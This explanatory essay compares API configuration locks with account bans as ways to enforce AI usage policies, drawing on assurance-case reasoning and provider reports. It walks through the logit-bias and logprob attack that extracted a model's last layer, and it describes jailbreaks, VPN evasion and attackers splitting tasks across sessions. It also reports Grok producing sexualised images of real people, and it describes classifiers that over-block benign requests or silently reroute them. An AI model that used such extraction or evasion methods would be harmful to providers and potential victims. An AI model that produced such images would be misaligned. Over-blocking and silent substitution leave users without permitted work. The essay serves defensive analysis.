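# Preventing prohibited uses of AI through API design versus banning accounts that break the rules

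## The two approaches and what an assurance case asks of them

Companies that offer AI models as an online service forbid some uses of them, such as fraud, impersonation and the production of child sexual abuse material. They can enforce these prohibitions in two ways. One is to design the service so that customers cannot request or complete a forbidden use. The other is to write the prohibition into the terms of service, look for customers who break it and close their accounts. Many companies do both, sometimes within a single product.

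Both methods depend on hosting. A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers, and customers never hold the model itself. Their software sends requests to it and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). A request is a short structured message. In the speech service that OpenAI's *Text to speech* documents, the customer names a model, supplies some text and picks a voice, and gets back an audio file. Each request carries a key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. Hosting lets the provider decide which fields a request may contain and which values those fields accept, inspect requests and answers, and stop honouring a key.

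Neither method works unless the provider hosts the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware and remove any checks that came with it, and the developer has no account to close. A contract can still cover some offline use. The *Prohibited Use Policy* of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, was last updated in October 2026 and also applies to offline and on-premises arrangements that the company has agreed to in writing. But a provider that doesn't see requests has to learn of violations some other way.

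### Rules, locks and bans

A usage policy is the provider's written rules on what customers may do with the model. The ElevenLabs policy is fairly typical in how it works. It applies even to people who use the model through a reseller or another company's app, and it counts failed attempts as violations. The company can remove content or restrict, suspend or terminate access, and users can appeal. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company notifies users when it confirms a violation, and after repeated violations it may remove their access to the AI products or restrict their whole Google account. Account termination, or a ban, means closing an account because its holder broke the provider's rules.

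A configuration lock is a restriction built into the service that the customer cannot change. It may be a missing function, a fixed setting, or a feature that stays off until the provider approves the customer. An entitlement is the permission that turns on such a feature for an approved account. Providers lock voice cloning, which is generating speech that sounds like a particular person from a short sample of their voice, in several ways. xAI offers it only in the United States, excluding Illinois, and lets only enterprise customers create voices through the API. OpenAI limits cloning from a recording to eligible customers, who must also upload a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent.

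Voice cloning is also useful for comparing the two approaches. Suppose two companies each sell a speech API under the same usage policy, which forbids cloning a voice without its owner's consent. The preset-voice provider offers a dozen voices recorded by hired actors and accepts no others. The open-cloning provider accepts a sample of any voice and bans customers it catches cloning without consent.

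Both companies are hypothetical but realistic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company released a speech API in November 2023 with six preset voices, although the underlying model could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. By then, ElevenLabs was selling voice cloning to users with a credit card. Real products also mix the two approaches. By late 2026, OpenAI let only customers with an entitlement clone voices from recordings, while any API customer could create a new voice from a written description but was instructed not to request imitation of a named person.

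The example raises the questions of which harms each provider stops and what each can prove. A provider may stop a good deal of abuse but be able to prove very little of that success.

### Before the event or after it

Auditors have long distinguished between safeguards that prevent problems and those that detect them. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, divides controls over financial reporting into preventive ones, which aim to keep errors or fraud from occurring, and detective ones, which aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, makes the same distinction in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*. GAO treats timing as the main difference and says that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how quickly the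 problems it finds are corrected.

A fixed list of voices is a preventive control, whereas a ban is a corrective one that depends on a person or system finding the violation before the provider can close the account. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in which a synthetic Joe Biden urged them not to vote. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*, reported that Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, had traced the audio to ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings that week and suspended the user once it had traced the recording to its creator. The headline calls this a ban, but the article describes a suspension, which may be temporary. ElevenLabs' own detection tool had put the likelihood that the phone recording was synthetic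 or came from ElevenLabs at 2%, and reported an 84% match only after Pindrop had cleaned up the audio. Because the calls had already gone out, the suspension could only hinder whatever that user planned next.

Three quantities describe how well banning works. The detection rate is the share of violating accounts that the provider finds. The time to ban runs from an account's first violation to its closure. The re-entry time is how long a banned user needs to regain access by any route, such as a new account or somebody else's. Providers more often publish threat reports than these figures. Threat reports describe malicious operations that the provider found and disrupted, so they cannot include the ones it missed.

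GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-efficient. In the rare situations where prevention would work better but managers cannot implement it, GAO advises them to strengthen and speed up detection. For AI providers, those situations are not rare. For example, no fixed setting can distinguish a recording that an actor has licensed from one that a fraudster has taken from a video. The preset-voice provider avoids this problem only by refusing both recordings, including the licensed one.

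Many providers try to get around this with a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts requests or answers into allowed and disallowed. A classifier that runs live can refuse a request before the model answers it, so by timing it is a preventive control. AWS's *Control behavior and guidance*, which documents the controls that Amazon's cloud customers can set on their own accounts, has a separate "proactive" category for similar checks, which examine a resource before the system creates it and refuse it if it fails. Those checks compare a technical setting with a technical rule, whereas a content classifier has to judge what a person means or intends and is sometimes wrong.

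*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, describes classifiers that estimate the probability that content is harmful. It treats these as monitoring, separate from access restrictions. Someone has to choose the score at which the service refuses a request. Lowering that score stops more violators but also turns away more innocent customers. The open-cloning provider could compare every uploaded sample with a library of politicians' voices and refuse the matches. It would miss some disguised or noisy samples and refuse a few people who sound like a politician. This kind of restriction is a probabilistic lock, which acts at the same point as any other lock but makes the kinds of errors a detector makes. A probabilistic lock and a ban are different safeguards even when they rely on the same classifier, and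 Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) list them separately in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A provider can set out its proof in an assurance case, as safety engineers do. Writers on AI usually call this a safety case. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which tries to bring AI safety cases closer to established engineering practice, also ties the argument to deployment in a given context. One of the definitions of *assurance case* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the case must be auditable and make its assumptions explicit.

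The readers of an assurance case may include the executives who decide on a release and outside evaluators. Customers need one as well. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that developers supply "component" safety cases with their models, because a model usually becomes part of someone else's system and suppliers in other safety-critical markets already provide such documents. An audiobook publisher that builds on a speech API, for example, would need one because it has to answer for its own product but cannot see inside the provider's.

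*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the parts of an assurance case. A claim asserts a property of something, for example "the train is safe" or "customers of this API cannot clone a voice from a recording". Evidence is an artefact that establishes a fact bearing directly on the claim. For the cloning claim, it might be the list of fields that the API accepts, or the results of a red team, people the provider engages to measure its safeguards by trying to get past them. An argument connects the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a fact that, if true, invalidates a step in the case.

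*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a stricter way of building assurance cases, makes the systematic search for defeaters part of the method. It distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Suppose the preset-voice provider claims that nobody can use its API to produce speech in the voice of a person who has not consented, and offers its fixed list of voices as evidence. OpenAI lists impressions among the things a customer can prompt its speech model to do. If the preset-voice provider's model can do the same, a customer might get a passable imitation of a senator from a hired actor's voice. That possibility undercuts the claim, because the fixed list is no longer enough to support it. A recording of a convincing imitation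 would rebut the claim. The provider can respond by testing how good the impressions get, or it can narrow its claim to say that no customer can give the model a recording to copy. The narrower claim survives this defeater but gives less assurance against impersonation.

The open-cloning provider needs a longer argument. It might claim that customers who clone voices without consent lose access before they do serious harm. That is true only if the provider finds them, acts in time and keeps them from coming straight back. A longer argument requires more confidence in each step to support the same confidence in its conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks that had only seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence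 in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, and they note that several different arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence. They also want people from outside the company to look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### Why the policy is not evidence

A usage policy is weak evidence that a provider prevents cloning without consent. The two providers' policies are identical, so the sentence forbidding such cloning would support both equally, even though one accepts any recording and the other accepts none. That sentence shows that customers had notice of the rule and that the provider has grounds to close an account, both of which a ban requires, but it does not show how often customers break the rule.

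In 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products on existing audio of one of its employees. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), four of them only required users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports concluded that these four had failed to take basic steps, and called for safeguards such as a technical mechanism to confirm the speaker's consent. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleged in a complaint that one of the four, Speechify, still relied on little more than the checkbox.

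Under the PCAOB's definitions, a control is deficient in design if it would miss its objective even when it works as intended. It is deficient in operation if the design is sound but the control does not run as designed. A tick box that correctly records every tick is still deficient in design, because a fraudster can tick it as easily as anyone else. An enforcement team that has good tools but reads its alerts a week late is deficient in operation.

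Under the same PCAOB standard, an auditor may not infer that a control works because other checks found no errors. The auditor has to test the control itself, though a clean record may affect how much testing is needed. The same reasoning applies when the open-cloning provider argues that it looked for violations and found few. A low number of bans could mean there are few abusers or that the detector is poor, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

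## How configuration locks work and where they leak

A configuration lock acts at some point between a customer's request and the model's answer. Where it acts determines what information it can use, and so which prohibited uses it can stop.

### The path of a request

The sample request in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's text interfaces, contains a key, a model name and a message asking for a one-sentence hello. A server typically handles such a request in five steps. It uses the key to find the customer's account (authentication). It checks that each field holds a permitted value and that the account has any entitlement the request needs. It then runs the model on the message, checks the output and sends the reply. A classifier can examine the message before the model runs, the output afterwards, or both.

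The simplest lock is to leave a function out. When a customer requests a spoken reply from this interface, the voice field accepts the name of a built-in voice or the ID of an existing custom voice. It does not accept a recording, so nobody can use it to submit a clip of a senator and get a reply in that voice. This lock applies when the interface checks the request's parameters, and it works the same way regardless of who the customer is or what they intend.

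The server enforces fixed and capped values at the same step. OpenAI limits temperature, which controls how random the output is, to between 0 and 2. It currently supports only one minimum storage time for a reusable prompt, 30 minutes. A server can compare a number with a limit without error, but the provider may have picked the wrong limit.

When a feature stays off without approval, the server has to check the account record as well as the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology work. The hard part is deciding whether an applicant really is a biologist, and that happens when the person applies. After that, the server only has to look up the result.

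Regional blocks also act before the model runs, but they depend on an estimate of where the customer is. xAI, for example, decided to withhold voice cloning from Illinois and from everywhere outside the United States. A server can estimate location from a billing address or a network address. A network address is easy to disguise with a virtual private network, which relays the user's traffic through another place.

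Rerouting sends a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it. The classifiers that trigger this lock check both the customer's request and what the model starts to produce.

Some controls that look like locks are optional for the customer. OpenAI's text interface has a moderation field that lets a customer have a separate model check the input and output and either score or block them. The customer can leave the field out, so it can restrict only the customer's users. If an audiobook publisher sets both checks to "block" in its app, readers cannot switch them off.

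### Two options that leaked part of a model

A server can check every field correctly and still allow a harmful combination of fields. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) demonstrated this with two ordinary API options that together revealed part of the model.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. One API option returned the log probabilities (logprobs) of the five most likely tokens. Another, logit bias, let customers add a number to the logits of tokens they chose, for instance to keep the model from using a particular word.

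The leak comes from the shape of the model's last layer. By that point the model has condensed the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a large table of weights, *W*, to get one logit for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here *p* is the prompt, *g(p)* is the condensed list and *z* is the list of logits. Importantly, *h* is much smaller than *l*. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used *h* = 4,096 and *l* = 100,000 as working figures for a model like OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each output of such a model is a list of 100,000 numbers, but the outputs can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. In a toy model with three tokens and *h* = 2, every output would be a point in three-dimensional space. All the points would lie on one plane, so a few of them would be enough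 to work out its tilt.

An attacker can therefore collect the logits for many different prompts and find how many it takes before each new list of logits is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the independent directions in a table of numbers, gives this count, which is *h*. It also gives *W* multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix, which is the last layer in a different coordinate system.

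No provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full lists of logits, so the attack had to reconstruct them from the two options. The attacker sends a prompt and notes the likeliest token, R. They send the prompt again with a large bias *B* on four other tokens, which pushes all four into the top five alongside R. If *y* stands for a reported logprob, then for each of the four tokens *i*

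z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

For example, if a bias of 40 puts a token's logit 36 above R's, its original logit was 4 below R's. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens four at a time takes 25,000 requests per prompt, though an attacker who only wants to know *h* can use a subset of the tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the value of *h* for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 figure. Finlayson and colleagues, who had found the same weakness independently, published their own estimate of that figure, 4,096, the same month. They had measured between 4,600 and 4,650, but argued that errors could only raise the measured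 value and that designers usually choose powers of two.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from the theft and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. The repair is more instructive because the providers could choose from several kinds of lock.

The researchers showed that a tighter cap would not have stopped the attack, which still works on an API that returns only the most likely token's logprob and allows a bias of only 0 or −1. Penalising any other token by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of that increase reveals the penalised token's probability. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, but customers use logit bias for legitimate purposes. The researchers also considered looking for suspicious patterns of requests, the approach closest to banning, but noted that attackers can often evade such detectors. Limiting the number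 of requests that use logit bias on each prompt would have required the provider to pool records across accounts, since an attacker can open several.

Google and OpenAI restricted the use of token biases together with the list of likeliest tokens. According to the researchers' web summary, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they notified the providers in December 2023, Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer reported that since about 4 March, tokens suppressed with a bias had still appeared in the list. The bias no longer affected the list, whose maximum length OpenAI had raised from five tokens to 20.

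In late 2026, OpenAI still documented both logit bias, with values from −100 to 100, and logprobs, with up to 20 per token. The reference page does not explain how the two interact, so a customer who wanted to rely on the restriction would have to test for it. Anthropic never needed the fix because it had never offered logit bias.

The restriction makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attacker with only logit bias can keep raising a token's score until the model chooses it, and so work out the original score. The best version Carlini and colleagues tested needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping the output space of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo costs about $16,000 without logprobs and about $500 with them. They add that one attacker could pay this once and publish the map, which would make later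 extractions cheaper for everybody. Logprobs also reveal which number format a model uses in its calculations, which Zhang, Rando and colleagues determined with only one API call in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*.

The server enforced the limits on both options without error, but the designers had not foreseen what someone could calculate from the permitted values.

### What the server does not know

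A lock can act only on the information the server has when a request arrives. This includes the contents of the request, the account record and whatever the provider can infer from the connection. The server cannot apply a rule that depends on any other fact.

Anthropic ran into this limit three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. On 12 June 2026 the US government, which had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026),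 the company suspended both models for everyone.

A regional block would not have complied with the order, because many foreign nationals live in the United States and many Americans live elsewhere. Checking the account holder's passport would have worked for some individual subscribers but not for a company that builds an app on the API, because the people typing into the app are that company's users, and the provider may know very little about them. OpenAI's text interface has an optional field where a customer can enter an identifier for each end user, and OpenAI recommends scrambling the username or email address first. The provider can use the resulting code to tell that two requests came from the same person, but not to learn that person's citizenship.

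Anthropic had begun to collect some identity documents. Gizmodo reported that a new clause in its privacy policy that month required users to verify their age or identity only "in certain circumstances". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to clients titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they now need internal controls to assess users' nationality.

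When a server lacks the information needed to apply a rule, such as a user's nationality, the provider can either admit everyone or block everyone. Anthropic blocked everyone, which was very effective at keeping out foreign nationals but also cut off every American customer. Anthropic complained that the government was in effect recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding.

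A provider can solve this by establishing the missing fact before the request arrives and storing it as an entitlement. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, had been available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. After the government gave its approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations. A server can easily check a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the order. It then returned to users worldwide, because their nationality no longer mattered.

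Entitlements take time to grant and require customers to hand over documents. The provider also learns only what it thought to ask. A verified security professional may still attack a system without its owner's permission, and no document collected in advance will reveal that.

### Rerouting and the safety margin

Intent is a harder fact to establish than nationality, because there is no document that proves it. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards show what a provider does instead. Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

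| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | aims to block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | blocks it for now |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign use | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | aims to allow it, with some mistaken blocks |

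Penetration testing means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, normally at the owner's request. The same prompt might come from a contracted tester or an attacker, and Anthropic writes that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The server receives neither piece of information, so Fable 5 refuses both until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to users it knows to be legitimate.

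Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier's blocking threshold low enough to stop many requests it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic, the margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores slightly too low and gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the safeguards. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak may gain access only to material inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

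Even an accurate classifier can block many legitimate users' requests, because harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one. Widening the safety margin might catch the remaining harmful request, but it would also block many more harmless ones.

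Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes false positives less disruptive. A student whose biology question sets off the classifier still gets an answer, so the provider can more easily accept a wide safety margin. Rerouting is safe only if the weaker model is weak in the relevant subject. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 because that model cannot give a malicious user as much help. Under the arrangement announced for the July relaunch, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8.

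Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked in this way. In August, it said it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. By then it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, and in its own tests biology requests fell back to the weaker model, Opus 5, about 85% less often. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

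The 85% reduction in fallbacks means the lock gets in the way less often, not that the classifier is more accurate, since a classifier that never fired would cut fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic also checked that the new version would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but readers would need to know what share of harmful requests each version missed to judge the trade-off.

The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic trained before the July relaunch flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists secure coding and debugging as benign uses, so these flags are errors by its own standard.

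Users also need to know when a lock affects their requests. At launch, Fable 5 silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Researchers who found the passage objected strongly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion" (Fortune, 2026). The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said users would see every such fallback and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

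Silence can be defended on security grounds, since an attacker who never sees the classifier fire cannot easily learn what triggers it. But an engineer comparing two designs needs to know which model produced each result, and a silent substitution could spoil weeks of work. I think the customers had the better case, especially since the people most likely to run into this lock were doing ordinary research.

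### Grok and the unlocked entrances

At first, Grok, xAI's chatbot, had few effective locks and relied on warnings. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked it to alter photos of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users needed only a picture and a few words to make Grok undress children or put them in sexualised positions. Anyone on X could use the image feature for free, within daily limits.

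X first responded by threatening users. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who used or prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders on the platform (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X applied the banning approach to a tool that could produce an image in moments and post it publicly. Even if X had punished every offender, the people in the photos would already have been harmed.

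Grok made a large number of sexualised images, though none of these figures estimates the total. According to Vergnolle, Grok generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. The research group AI Forensics examined images from a set of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, published between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of those images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

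~~~
~~~

On 9 January xAI began requiring a subscription to generate or edit images on X, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that people could still generate them without one in the separate Grok app. A subscription is a weak entitlement because it only requires users to pay, though it may also help the company identify offenders. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) called that logic "reactive", since it applies after Grok has made the image and puts no meaningful limit on the model. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

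Real restrictions followed on 14 January. X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It also announced a regional block on generating such images where they are illegal (*Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a summary by the law firm RPC). The first measure was presumably a probabilistic lock, because telling whether a photo shows a real person and whether the clothing is revealing requires a judgement about content.

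Nine reporters then tested it for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), giving Grok photos of fully clothed people and asking for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Many of the prompts stated that the subject did not consent. The reporters sent 98 prompts in all. TechStory reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the 55 prompts in the first batch, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had described the subject as especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person.

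The test was small, and the reporters chose prompts to probe the safeguards, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users got such images. The test does show that the lock failed on easy cases, because the reporters had stated that the subjects did not consent, which a classifier may otherwise struggle to infer. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused similar requests from Reuters, according to dev.ua, so refusing was technically feasible.

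Where a lock fails matters as much as how often it fails. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters article in the Irish Examiner, reports that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, but the Grok chatbot still complied with requests. The paywall had left a similar gap five days before the January restrictions, when it covered X but not the app. In both cases the company had locked one product surface (a route by which people reach a model) and left another open.

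Hosted models usually have several such routes. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it restored its own apps and API first and had to re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft separately. OpenAI accepts voices created from written descriptions in a product called Live but not in its chat completions interface, so a customer reading the documentation for that interface might conclude that the function does not exist. A provider can avoid many gaps by putting the lock in the service that runs the model, because requests from every surface must pass through it. If it puts the lock in the code for one app or account, it has to build and test it again for each of the others. Public replies on X were the most visible route to Grok's images, and closing that route first probably reduced their spread, but a person who wanted to humiliate a colleague privately could still use the chatbot.

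Regulators have been slow to reach findings. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later it called the restrictions a "welcome development" but kept the case open (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*). The UK Information Commissioner's Office also began an inquiry. In reply to a Freedom of Information request, Ofcom confirmed that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI. Before issuing one, it must give the company a provisional decision and a chance to respond. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in mid-October (Ofcom, 2026). If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

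The European Commission had not decided its case either when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle's review is harsher than anything the regulators have yet concluded. EU law requires X to assess the risks its services create, but none of the three annual reports it had published mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their assessments.

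## How violations are detected and accounts closed

If an API doesn't prevent a prohibited use, the provider has to find the customers responsible. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. Investigators could have studied only a tiny share of them, so automated systems must do most of this work. A team at Anthropic examines the most serious cases more closely. The company's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in that team's work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

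OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a case that went through most of these steps. A network of ChatGPT users ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated law enforcement agencies. OpenAI judged that they were very likely in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The scammers often combined schemes, for example by winning someone's trust with a fake dating profile and then suggesting a fraudulent investment in cryptocurrency or gold.

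### Signals

An investigation can start with an automated flag. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that it has instructed or trained to recognise a specific type of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Several can run on the same conversation at once. For images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic also uses hash matching, which computes a code from each uploaded image and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. In the first half of the year, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Hash matching produced 12,614 of these, and a classifier that looks for abuse images missing from the databases of known images produced another 2,018.

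A blocked request can also lead investigators to other violations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to identify and engineer mutations that would enhance the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. A classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but the research was to take place at a military institute, and Anthropic kept investigating. It found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Leaving a function out of the API would have given investigators much less evidence, because customers who read the documentation won't try to use a function that isn't there.

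Other leads come from outside the company. Of the nine influence operations in the September report, Anthropic found seven through its own detections and investigations and two through tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian speaker who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's warning about offenders who had returned to its service led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

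The Cambodian investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI does not say what the lead contained, but WhatsApp was well placed to notice the network, which contacted its targets there and on Telegram. WhatsApp could see accounts sending strangers the messages that OpenAI could see the scammers drafting and translating.

### Linking accounts

A tip may concern only one account, so investigators have to look for others under the same control. OpenAI describes the Cambodian accounts as a coordinated network but does not explain how it connected them. Anthropic gives more detail about its cases. A French advertising agency set up about 70 fake local news sites that looked independent, but it registered their domains within ten weeks and hosted them behind a single deployment. Investigators traced that deployment to one Claude account. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts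 to generate fake news in fixed batches. Officials at Iranian propaganda institutions registered through virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers but revealed their locations, employers and roles in conversations with Claude.

Anthropic found that two Chinese surveillance operations shared an exit point on a commercial virtual private network. This is a useful clue but a weak link, because such a service may route thousands of unrelated customers through the same address. Banning everyone who used that address would lock out many innocent people.

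Even when a company links accounts correctly, it may close some that broke no rule on their own. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. The group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says it banned accounts associated with the group, but doesn't say whether it closed all nine. There is a good case for closing them all, because the group could otherwise move the drone project to one of the other eight, but doing so means judging the people behind the accounts rather than how each account was used.

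### Review

Investigators then work out what the accounts were doing, which is often hard to tell from a single request. A Moscow procurement manager evading European export controls asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which looked mundane. A weapons cell in Yemen hid the purpose of its missile guidance software by splitting the work across many sessions. Such customers are hard to catch with a classifier that judges one exchange at a time, but an investigator who reads the whole history may see their purpose quickly.

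In the Cambodian case, the wider history also raised the possibility that some of the people typing the scam messages had been trafficked and forced to do it. Alongside fake investment experts and forged passports, OpenAI found job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas, records of employees' debts and disciplinary fines, and conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish each person's circumstances, and a ban closes the accounts of coerced workers and their bosses alike.

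Review is hardest when the same work can help or harm. Anthropic describes two research projects on venoms and toxins that could have led to painkillers or to incapacitating weapons. Its biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were using Claude from unsupported regions. The stated reason for a ban may therefore differ from what worried the investigators.

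### Response, appeal and reuse

Anthropic's published options are to warn a user or to suspend or end their access. As an intermediate step, it may require identity verification from holders of accounts that show signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. When a provider has found only some of a group's accounts, banning them at once may alert the rest of the group, but waiting gives the whole group more time to do harm. Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

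OpenAI banned the Cambodian accounts and shared technical indicators with other companies and with "relevant authorities", which it does not name. Banning an account and telling the police are separate decisions. OpenAI had earlier banned an account without alerting the police, and the account's owner later carried out the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

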